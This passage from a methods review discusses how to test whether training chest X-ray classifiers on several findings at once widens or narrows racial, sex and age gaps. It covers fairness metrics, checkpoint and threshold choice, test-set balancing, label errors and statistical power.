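Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, compared joint and single-task training when accuracy happened to be almost the same. They used two pairs of ordinary tasks, with no demographic head. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the networks predicted the labels "attractive" and "smiling". In census data, they predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 and whether the person had capital gains. Each single-task network had the same architecture as the joint one, minus the other task's head. The table gives averages over 100 runs, and the gaps are differences in false positive rate between men and women.

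| Task | Error, single-task | Error, joint | Gap, single-task | Gap, joint | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 0.2030 | 0.2035 | 0.2716 | 0.2846 | +4.8% |
| Smiling | 0.0784 | 0.0783 | 0.0145 | 0.0137 | −5.4% |
| Income | 0.1659 | 0.1656 | 0.1200 | 0.1205 | +0.3% |
| Capital gains | 0.1313 | 0.1299 | 0.0661 | 0.0738 | +11.6% |

Joint training changed the error by about 1% at most, but it changed three of the four gaps by 5% to 12%, not all in the same direction. The differences in accuracy are probably too small to explain this, so it is fairly good evidence that joint training can affect the gaps directly. The effects are modest, however, and the largest is 1.3 percentage points in absolute terms. They also don't necessarily mean that the encoder represents either sex better or worse, because a change in how often the model predicts positive can alter a false positive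 rate without changing the error much. The networks had only two tasks, and neither dataset is medical.

To summarize results over several tasks, Wang and colleagues divide each joint result by its single-task counterpart. Their average relative error (ARE) and average relative fairness gap (ARFG) are

$$\text{ARE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\text{Err}_t}{\text{Err}_t^{\text{single}}}, \qquad \text{ARFG} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\text{gap}_t}{\text{gap}_t^{\text{single}}}$$

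Values below 1 favour joint training. Division keeps a task with large errors or gaps from dominating the average, which can change the conclusion. For the two CelebA tasks, the plain average of the gaps rises by 4%, from 0.143 to 0.149, while the ARFG is 0.997, which suggests no change. One gap grew and the other shrank, but this can't be seen from either figure.

The ARFG can mislead when single-task gaps are small, because they are the denominators of its ratios. If a sex gap grows from 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points for one of 14 findings and the other 13 gaps stay the same, the ARFG is 1.14, although hardly any patients are affected. When there is no real gap, the measured single-task gap may be close to zero by chance, and the ratio can then take almost any value. Reporting the ARE and ARFG side by side also does not adjust one for the other. A joint model with an ARE and an ARFG of 0.9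 might have smaller gaps entirely because of the ceiling.

Selecting models from a Pareto front can have a larger effect than joint training itself. For the census data, the averages over 100 runs give an ARFG of about 1.06. Wang and colleagues also trained 20,000 joint models on the same two tasks, varying the task weights but adding no fairness penalty. They found the Pareto front on the test data and reported one point near the middle of the accuracy range, with an ARFG of 0.34 and an ARE of 1.10. The same kind of training appears to widen the gaps slightly in the first analysis and to cut them by two-thirds in the second, with 10% more errors. Some of that difference reflects real trade-offs between task weights, but choosing among thousands of models on the test data also favors models that scored well there by chance. A front for 14-finding radiograph models would need the same number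 of runs as the single-task front it is compared with, and a separate set of images for the final measurement.

*Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) combines balanced accuracy and the gap into a single score, called FATE, and reports it alongside the separate results. Any such score has to set how much lost accuracy a smaller gap can offset. If proportional changes count equally, halving a gap from 0.04 to 0.02 offsets halving the model's accuracy.

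## Designing the experiment and testing the difference

The most direct experiment would train some networks on one finding and others on several, all without demographic heads, and compare the subgroup gaps for a finding that every network detects. Pleural effusion is a good target because it is common and Glocker and colleagues still found racial gaps for it after balancing their test set. In the protocol below, the main outcome is the difference in true positive rate (TPR) between White and Black patients, and most patient numbers come from Glocker and colleagues' CheXpert sample.

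### Keeping the two schemes comparable

Every network should train on the same images, and no patient should have images in both the training and test sets. *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification* (2018) noted a considerable spread in AUROC and suggested that it came from the choice of split, the random starting weights and the randomness of training. All encoders should therefore start from the same ImageNet weights, and all effusion heads from the same random weights. Images with an uncertain effusion label should be excluded from both single-task and multitask training, since otherwise only the multitask networks would learn from them.

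Each scheme needs its own search for a good learning rate and weight decay. According to *NTKMTL* (2025), the old settings for an 11-task benchmark had kept both single-task and multitask networks from converging smoothly, making comparisons between them unfair. A different batch size and learning-rate schedule improved both. *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) tunes every method separately for a similar reason, citing evidence that poor tuning can create a false appearance of improvement.

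An equal tuning budget can mean the same total number of runs for each training scheme or the same number of settings per network. With 12 settings per network, as in Yang and colleagues' study, 14 single-task models take 168 runs and a joint model takes 12. Giving the joint model 168 runs would equalize the totals, but it would also give joint training 14 times as many chances to find a good setting for effusion. A better rule for this experiment is to allow 12 settings per network and choose the joint model's setting by its effusion results alone, so that each scheme has 12 chances. The models trained with the other settings are worth keeping, because comparing the schemes at equal accuracy requires models with a range of AUROCs.

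Network size raises the same problem. As *Neural Multivariate Regression* (2025) points out, replacing one multitask network with $n$ single-task networks takes roughly $n$ times as many weights. Fourteen DenseNet-121 encoders have about 98 million weights in total, compared with seven million for one shared encoder. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, show how much the choice of baseline can matter. They trained a small network on up to five tasks, such as estimating depth and finding edges in pictures of building interiors. The table gives the average improvement in loss from joint training:

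| Tasks in the joint network | Compared with single-task networks of the same size | Compared with single-task networks of the same total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −7.6% | −1.2% |
| 3 | −7.2% | +4.2% |
| 4 | −10.7% | +4.9% |
| 5 | −19.0% | +0.3% |

Compute here means the number of multiplications and additions per image, not the number of weights. With five tasks, joint training was much worse than separate training by one standard and slightly better by the other.

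To find out how sharing an encoder affects the gap, researchers should use identical encoders for single-task and joint training, so that only the extra losses differ. Matching the total size instead would mean shrinking each single-task encoder to half a million weights, which would change its accuracy for reasons unrelated to sharing. Testing a wider joint encoder as well would be useful, because if joint training widens the gap with the ordinary encoder but not with the wider one, the likely cause is a shortage of capacity. Size can also change which tasks benefit from being trained together. When Standley and colleagues repeated their two-task experiments with a network four times as large, joint training helped far more often, and the results for individual pairs hardly correlated with the earlier ones (0.08).

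### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers usually save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after every epoch and keep the best one, which is not always the last. In *SwinCheX* (2022), a transformer for chest radiographs, AUROC declined slightly after a certain point in training.

A joint network may have no single best checkpoint, because performance on its tasks can peak at different points in training. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, trained one network on four kinds of prediction from intensive care records and found that the tasks began to overfit at very different rates. Weighting the tasks reduced the problem but did not remove it. Koh, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *mSFT*, found the same when training language models on ten datasets at once. In one model, accuracy peaked after 1.25 epochs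 on algebra problems and after 2.75 on science questions.

The following invented AUROCs show how an average can put one finding at a disadvantage:

| Epoch | Effusion | Cardiomegaly | Pneumothorax | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.880 | 0.850 | 0.760 | 0.830 |
| 6 | 0.890 | 0.840 | 0.820 | 0.850 |
| 10 | 0.870 | 0.810 | 0.855 | 0.845 |

The average is best at epoch 6. Effusion is also at its best there, but pneumothorax is 0.035 worse than at its own best epoch. A single-task network would keep its own best epoch, so joint training could look worse even if sharing an encoder had no effect. Yang and colleagues' choice of hyperparameters raises the same problem. If the pneumothorax gap also changed between epochs 6 and 10, the change would look like an effect of sharing the encoder.

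Choosing by total validation loss could be even worse. *AutoMixAlign* (2025), a paper on language models, warns that the losses of different tasks are often on different scales. In the NIH data, a model that predicts each finding's prevalence for every image has a cross-entropy of about 0.47 for infiltration and 0.015 for hernia, so a change in performance on hernia would barely affect the total.

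The main analysis should select the checkpoint with the highest validation AUROC for each finding, under both multitask and single-task training. A second analysis should use one checkpoint for all 14 findings, because a hospital that chooses a multitask network for convenience will not want to run 14 copies of it.

All networks should also train for the same number of epochs, with the checkpoint chosen afterwards. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for choosing a checkpoint on 26 tabular and two image datasets, and no rule was best everywhere. Choosing by the measure of interest often did at least as well as choosing by validation loss when every epoch was available, but it could do worse when the same rule also decided when to stop training. The checkpoint has to be chosen again whenever the set of findings changes, since Koh and colleagues found that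 dropping one of their ten datasets moved the best stopping points of the others by an average of 0.91 epochs.

### Adding findings step by step

Comparing a network trained on one finding with a network trained on 14 can show that the gap changes, but not which findings are responsible. Training networks on two and four findings would show whether the change builds up gradually or comes mostly from one added finding. Standley and colleagues trained a network for each of the 31 possible combinations of five tasks. Fourteen findings have 16,383 combinations, and there are 286 ways to add just three other findings to effusion, so researchers would have to choose a few sets in advance.

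Cardiomegaly and pneumothorax are good first labels to train jointly with effusion in MIMIC-CXR. Cardiomegaly is correlated with age almost as strongly as effusion is, while pneumothorax is not correlated with age. If joint training affects the age gap for effusion by strengthening the model's encoding of age, adding cardiomegaly should have a larger effect than adding pneumothorax.

However, cardiomegaly is also about four times as common as pneumothorax in these data, so it provides many more positive images. Partner findings can differ in difficulty too, and a rare finding is not necessarily a hard one. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026), the NIH training data contained 12,375 images with infiltration and 128 with a hernia, but the rarest findings had the highest AUROCs (0.81 to 0.83, against 0.73 to 0.76 for the most common). On CheXpert, the same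 code gave the opposite pattern, with AUROCs of 0.84 for common findings and 0.78 for rare ones. A study that varies only the number of findings could therefore easily fail to separate the effects of rarity and difficulty.

Researchers should judge a partner task by its effect on effusion classification, not by its own AUROC. In Standley and colleagues' smaller network, adding surface orientation estimation improved all four other tasks by an average of 6.2%, although the results for surface orientation itself got 4.8% worse.

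An added task can also change training without teaching the network anything about the chest. Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest that multitask training acts as a regularizer, which limits overfitting. To test for this, researchers could add a control task by randomly shuffling the cardiomegaly labels among the training images. This keeps the prevalence and the extra head but breaks the connection between label and image. If training with the shuffled labels changes the effusion gap as much as training with the real ones, shared disease features are probably not the reason. The control is imperfect because a large network can memorize random labels, which may use up capacity that a real finding would not.

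A second control would be to shuffle the cardiomegaly labels only among patients of the same age band, sex and race. The labels would then keep their association with those attributes but lose any other association with the image. If this control changes the effusion gap and full shuffling does not, demographic information is the likely cause.

### Setting the threshold

Each network should use one threshold for all groups, since separate thresholds would remove some of the gap the experiment is meant to measure. The rule for choosing that threshold can still favor one training scheme. A common rule is to maximize the F1 score, which for a calibrated model puts the threshold at half the highest F1 score it can reach. If joint training raises that score from 0.60 to 0.80, the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.40, which alone may change the gap.

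Fixing the overall specificity avoids this problem. Glocker and colleagues set each model's threshold so that its false positive rate (FPR) over all patients was 0.20 (a specificity of 0.80). Both training schemes then have the same FPR, and any difference in TPR comes from how the models score sick patients. Researchers should set the threshold on validation images and report the FPR on the test images, which will differ slightly from the target.

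Two studies from 2026 show why AUROC cannot replace this analysis. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, trained a DenseNet-121 jointly on effusion, cardiomegaly and atelectasis in MIMIC-CXR. In each small batch of training images, their method finds the group whose positive images have the lowest average probability and the group whose negative images have the highest. It adds a penalty when the lowest-scoring positives in the first group fall below the highest-scoring negatives in the batch, and a matching penalty for the second group's negatives. They measured disparity as

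$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\min_g \text{TPR}_g}{\max_g \text{TPR}_g} + \frac{\min_g \text{FPR}_g}{\max_g \text{FPR}_g}\right)$$

Averaged over age, race and sex, the disparity fell from 0.254 with ordinary training to 0.127, while overall AUROC fell only from 0.749 to 0.742, so comparing AUROCs alone would have missed the difference. The disparity measure uses ratios, however, so a gap between FPRs of 0.02 and 0.04 counts as much as one between 0.20 and 0.40. The sample also includes only patients with at least one of the three conditions, so the error rates do not describe a hospital's usual mix of patients.

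Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, kept the scores the same and changed only the thresholds for rare findings. Their first rule for setting thresholds maximized F1, and the second maximized the TPR of the worst-served group, as long as at least 5% of positive calls were correct. The table gives miss rates averaged over the rare findings and the number of positive calls for those findings per 100 studies.

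| | VinDr-CXR, best F1 | VinDr-CXR, worst-group rule | MIMIC-CXR, best F1 | MIMIC-CXR, worst-group rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, all patients | 0.471 | 0.269 | 0.866 | 0.741 |
| Miss rate, worse-served sex | 0.507 | 0.157 | 0.912 | 0.795 |
| Miss rate, worst-served age group | 0.633 | 0.133 | 0.983 | 0.873 |
| Positive calls per 100 studies | 4.9 | 38.9 | 6.4 | 19.3 |

Every model's AUROC is the same under both rules, for every group and finding. The lower miss rates came with many more false alarms. On VinDr-CXR, the second rule produced eight times as many positive calls as the first. Requiring at least 10% of positive calls to be correct reduced the number of calls to 18.2 per 100 studies and still gave a miss rate of 0.313.

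The results for VinDr-CXR are very imprecise because its test set has only 56 positive labels for the five rare findings, including three for atelectasis. Sex is available for 49% of the test images and age for 31%, which may be why the worse-served sex can have a lower miss rate than all patients combined. The MIMIC-CXR results are more reliable because they rest on 2,889 positive labels. In that dataset, the threshold change lowered the miss rate of the worse-served sex by 12 percentage points, while the five training methods that Pham and colleagues compared differed by less than 4 points. Researchers should therefore fix the threshold rule before they look at any test results.

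For rare findings, researchers should also report precision, the share of positive calls that are correct. *Integrating Unimodal and Vision-Language Representations in Latent Space* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.865 for the label "Pleural Other" but an average precision of only 0.104.

### Balancing the test set

Researchers can resample the test set, as Glocker and colleagues did, to estimate what the gap would be if White and Black patients had the same age mix and effusion prevalence. The procedure can take the following steps:

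1. Choose a target mix, such as the age distribution and effusion prevalence of the whole test set.
2. Divide each racial group's images into cells by age band and effusion label.
3. Draw images with replacement from every cell until each group matches the target.
4. Apply the original threshold and calculate each group's TPR and FPR.
5. Repeat the draw many times and average the results.

Suppose that 60% of the Black patients with an effusion are under 65, and that the target share is 40%. If the model's TPR is 0.70 for the younger patients and 0.80 for the older ones, the group's overall TPR is 0.74 before balancing and 0.76 after. The age mix would then account for two percentage points of the gap.

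The method assumes that the images in each cell are representative of the patients they stand for. This assumption fails if, for example, Black patients over 80 reach the hospital only when they are severely ill, because their effusions would then be larger and easier to see. The method also needs enough images in every cell. Balancing for effusion does not balance the groups for pneumothorax, so each finding requires its own resampled set. Researchers should also report the original gap, because the hospital's real patients are not balanced.

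Resampling adds no information, but it can make a result look more precise. In Glocker and colleagues' CheXpert results, the 95% interval for the TPR of Black patients with an effusion was 0.68 to 0.74 in the original test set and 0.71 to 0.73 in the resampled one, although the resampled set contained no new patients. The interval probably narrowed because the calculation treated repeated copies of an image as separate observations. In the example above, balancing should make the estimate less precise, because the older patients' images count for more. The balanced sample would give about the same precision as an unweighted sample 86% the size of the original.

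### Label errors that differ by group

Resampling cannot correct wrong labels. *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (Santomartino et al., 2024) tested four programs that extract labels from radiology reports, including the CheXpert labeler. Three radiologists read 692 MIMIC-CXR reports, balanced by age, sex and race, and 3,665 reports from Indiana University. The CheXpert labeler agreed with them on 90.2% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and 92.6% of the Indiana ones. Three of the programs had their highest error rates for patients over 80, averaging 15.8%. The fourth, GPT-4, had its highest error rate, 8.3%, for patients aged 60 to 80. AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays* quotes the researchers' suggestion that such errors may explain some of the bias in image classifiers.

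Wrong labels distort TPR in much the same way as AUROC. If $r_g$ is again the share of positive labels in group $g$ that are correct, and the model treats wrongly labeled images like other negatives, the measured TPR is

$$r_g\,\text{TPR}_g + (1-r_g)\,\text{FPR}_g$$

Differences in label accuracy can make a model appear to have an age gap when it has none. If a model has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 in every age group, but 90% of positive labels are correct for younger patients and 80% for those over 80, the measured TPRs are 0.74 and 0.68, a gap of 6 points.

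The comparison between schemes is less sensitive to errors in the test labels, because both schemes use the same ones. If joint training raised the true TPR to 0.85 in both age groups, the measured gap would grow only from 6 to 6.5 points. Errors in the training labels are harder to dismiss, because in a joint network errors in one finding's labels can also affect predictions for the other findings.

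Radiologists could partly fix this by relabeling a sample of test reports with equal numbers from each age band. Zhang and colleagues' radiologist relabeled reports for "No Finding", but without balancing the sample by age. Researchers could then estimate $r_g$ for each finding, which they cannot do from the published error rates because those combine false positives with false negatives. Newer software would also help. The review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes CheXbert, a language model trained to label reports, as significantly more accurate than rule-based programs. But better labeling of reports cannot recover an effusion that the original radiologist missed, so if radiologists miss more disease in one group, someone has to read the images again.

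### How small a difference the experiment can detect

The CheXpert test set of Glocker and colleagues has 38,240 images, which sounds like plenty. Only 897 of them show an effusion in a Black patient, however, compared with 12,152 in White patients. If a model's TPR is 0.80 in both groups, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{897} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{12{,}152}} = 0.0138$$

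The 95% interval is ±1.96 standard errors, or about ±2.7 percentage points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, so even with an unlimited number of White patients, the interval would be ±2.6 points.

This calculation treats every image as independent, but the 2,746 test images of Black patients come from only 879 people. If each patient with an effusion has three positive images, and the model's errors on any two images of the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the variance doubles and the interval grows to ±3.8 points.

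The quantity of interest is the difference between two such gaps. With W for White patients and B for Black patients,

$$D = \big(\text{TPR}_W^{\text{joint}} - \text{TPR}_B^{\text{joint}}\big) - \big(\text{TPR}_W^{\text{single}} - \text{TPR}_B^{\text{single}}\big)$$

If White patients start with the higher TPR, a positive $D$ means that joint training widened the gap. Researchers should keep the signs of the gaps, because a gap defined as the best group's TPR minus the worst group's can never be negative, so chance alone makes it positive.

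Both schemes should be tested on the same patients, because a patient whose effusion is hard to see is hard for both models, and much of that difficulty cancels out in $D$. A paired bootstrap makes use of this:

1. Draw patients at random with replacement, until there are as many as in the test set.
2. Include all images of each patient, as many times as the patient was drawn.
3. Calculate both schemes' gaps on these images, and subtract to get $D$.
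4. Repeat 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

For a balanced test set, the resampling to equal age and prevalence belongs inside this loop, after the first two steps. Pham and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to compare their threshold rules on VinDr-CXR. The estimated reduction in the miss rate of the worse-served sex was 35 points, with an interval from 13 to 57. Even a very large effect can be hard to measure precisely with few positive images.

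The bootstrap accounts only for the choice of test patients. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed also have different gaps, so the experiment needs several runs per scheme. Kurian and colleagues used six. Suppose that the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that the joint and single-task models disagree on 10% of positive images, half in each direction. The interval for $D$ is then approximately as follows:

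| What the calculation includes | 95% interval, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Different test patients for each scheme | ±3.8 |
| Same patients for both schemes | ±2.1 |
| Same patients, with repeat images | ±3.0 |
| Also variation between runs, one run per scheme | ±5.1 |
| Five runs per scheme | ±3.6 |
| Twenty runs per scheme | ±3.2 |

Using five runs instead of one helps a great deal, but increasing to twenty adds little because the number of patients becomes the limit.

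Multiple testing makes small effects even harder to detect. With 14 findings, one comparison for each of three attributes, and both TPR and FPR, there are 84 tests. If joint training had no effect, about four would still be significant at the 5% level on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 84. With five runs per scheme, an 80% chance of detecting an effect on the effusion gap requires an effect of about 5.1 points without the correction and about 7.8 points with it. For comparison, adding race and sex heads widened the effusion gap in MIMIC-CXR by 7 points, and the largest effect of joint training in Wang and colleagues' experiments with photographs and census data was 1.3 points.

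Researchers can avoid most of this loss by naming one main test in advance, such as whether training on 14 findings instead of one changes the racial gap in TPR for effusion. The other 83 tests would then be exploratory, and researchers could apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure to them, as Glocker and colleagues did in their analysis of features. This procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries among the significant results, and it remains valid when the tests are correlated, as they would be here.

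Using more patients helps with every test. The MIMIC-CXR test set has 1,819 images of Black patients with an effusion, which would shrink the first interval in this example from ±2.7 to ±2.0 points. Testing on MIMIC-CXR would also show whether the effect appears at a second hospital, since gaps often differ between hospitals. Researchers could also use cross-validation, dividing the CheXpert patients into five parts and training five times, each time testing on a different part. All 3,076 images of Black patients with an effusion would then serve as test images, but this would take five times as much computing.

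The extra patients matter most if joint training has little or no effect. If the experiment found a $D$ of 1 point with an interval from −2.6 to 4.6, the result would not be significant, but it would not show that joint training leaves the gap unchanged either. To support that claim, the whole interval would have to lie within a margin chosen in advance, such as ±2 points. With the ordinary CheXpert test set, the interval would be ±3.0 points even after unlimited training runs, which is too wide for that margin. With cross-validation, it would be about ±1.6 points before counting the variation between runs.
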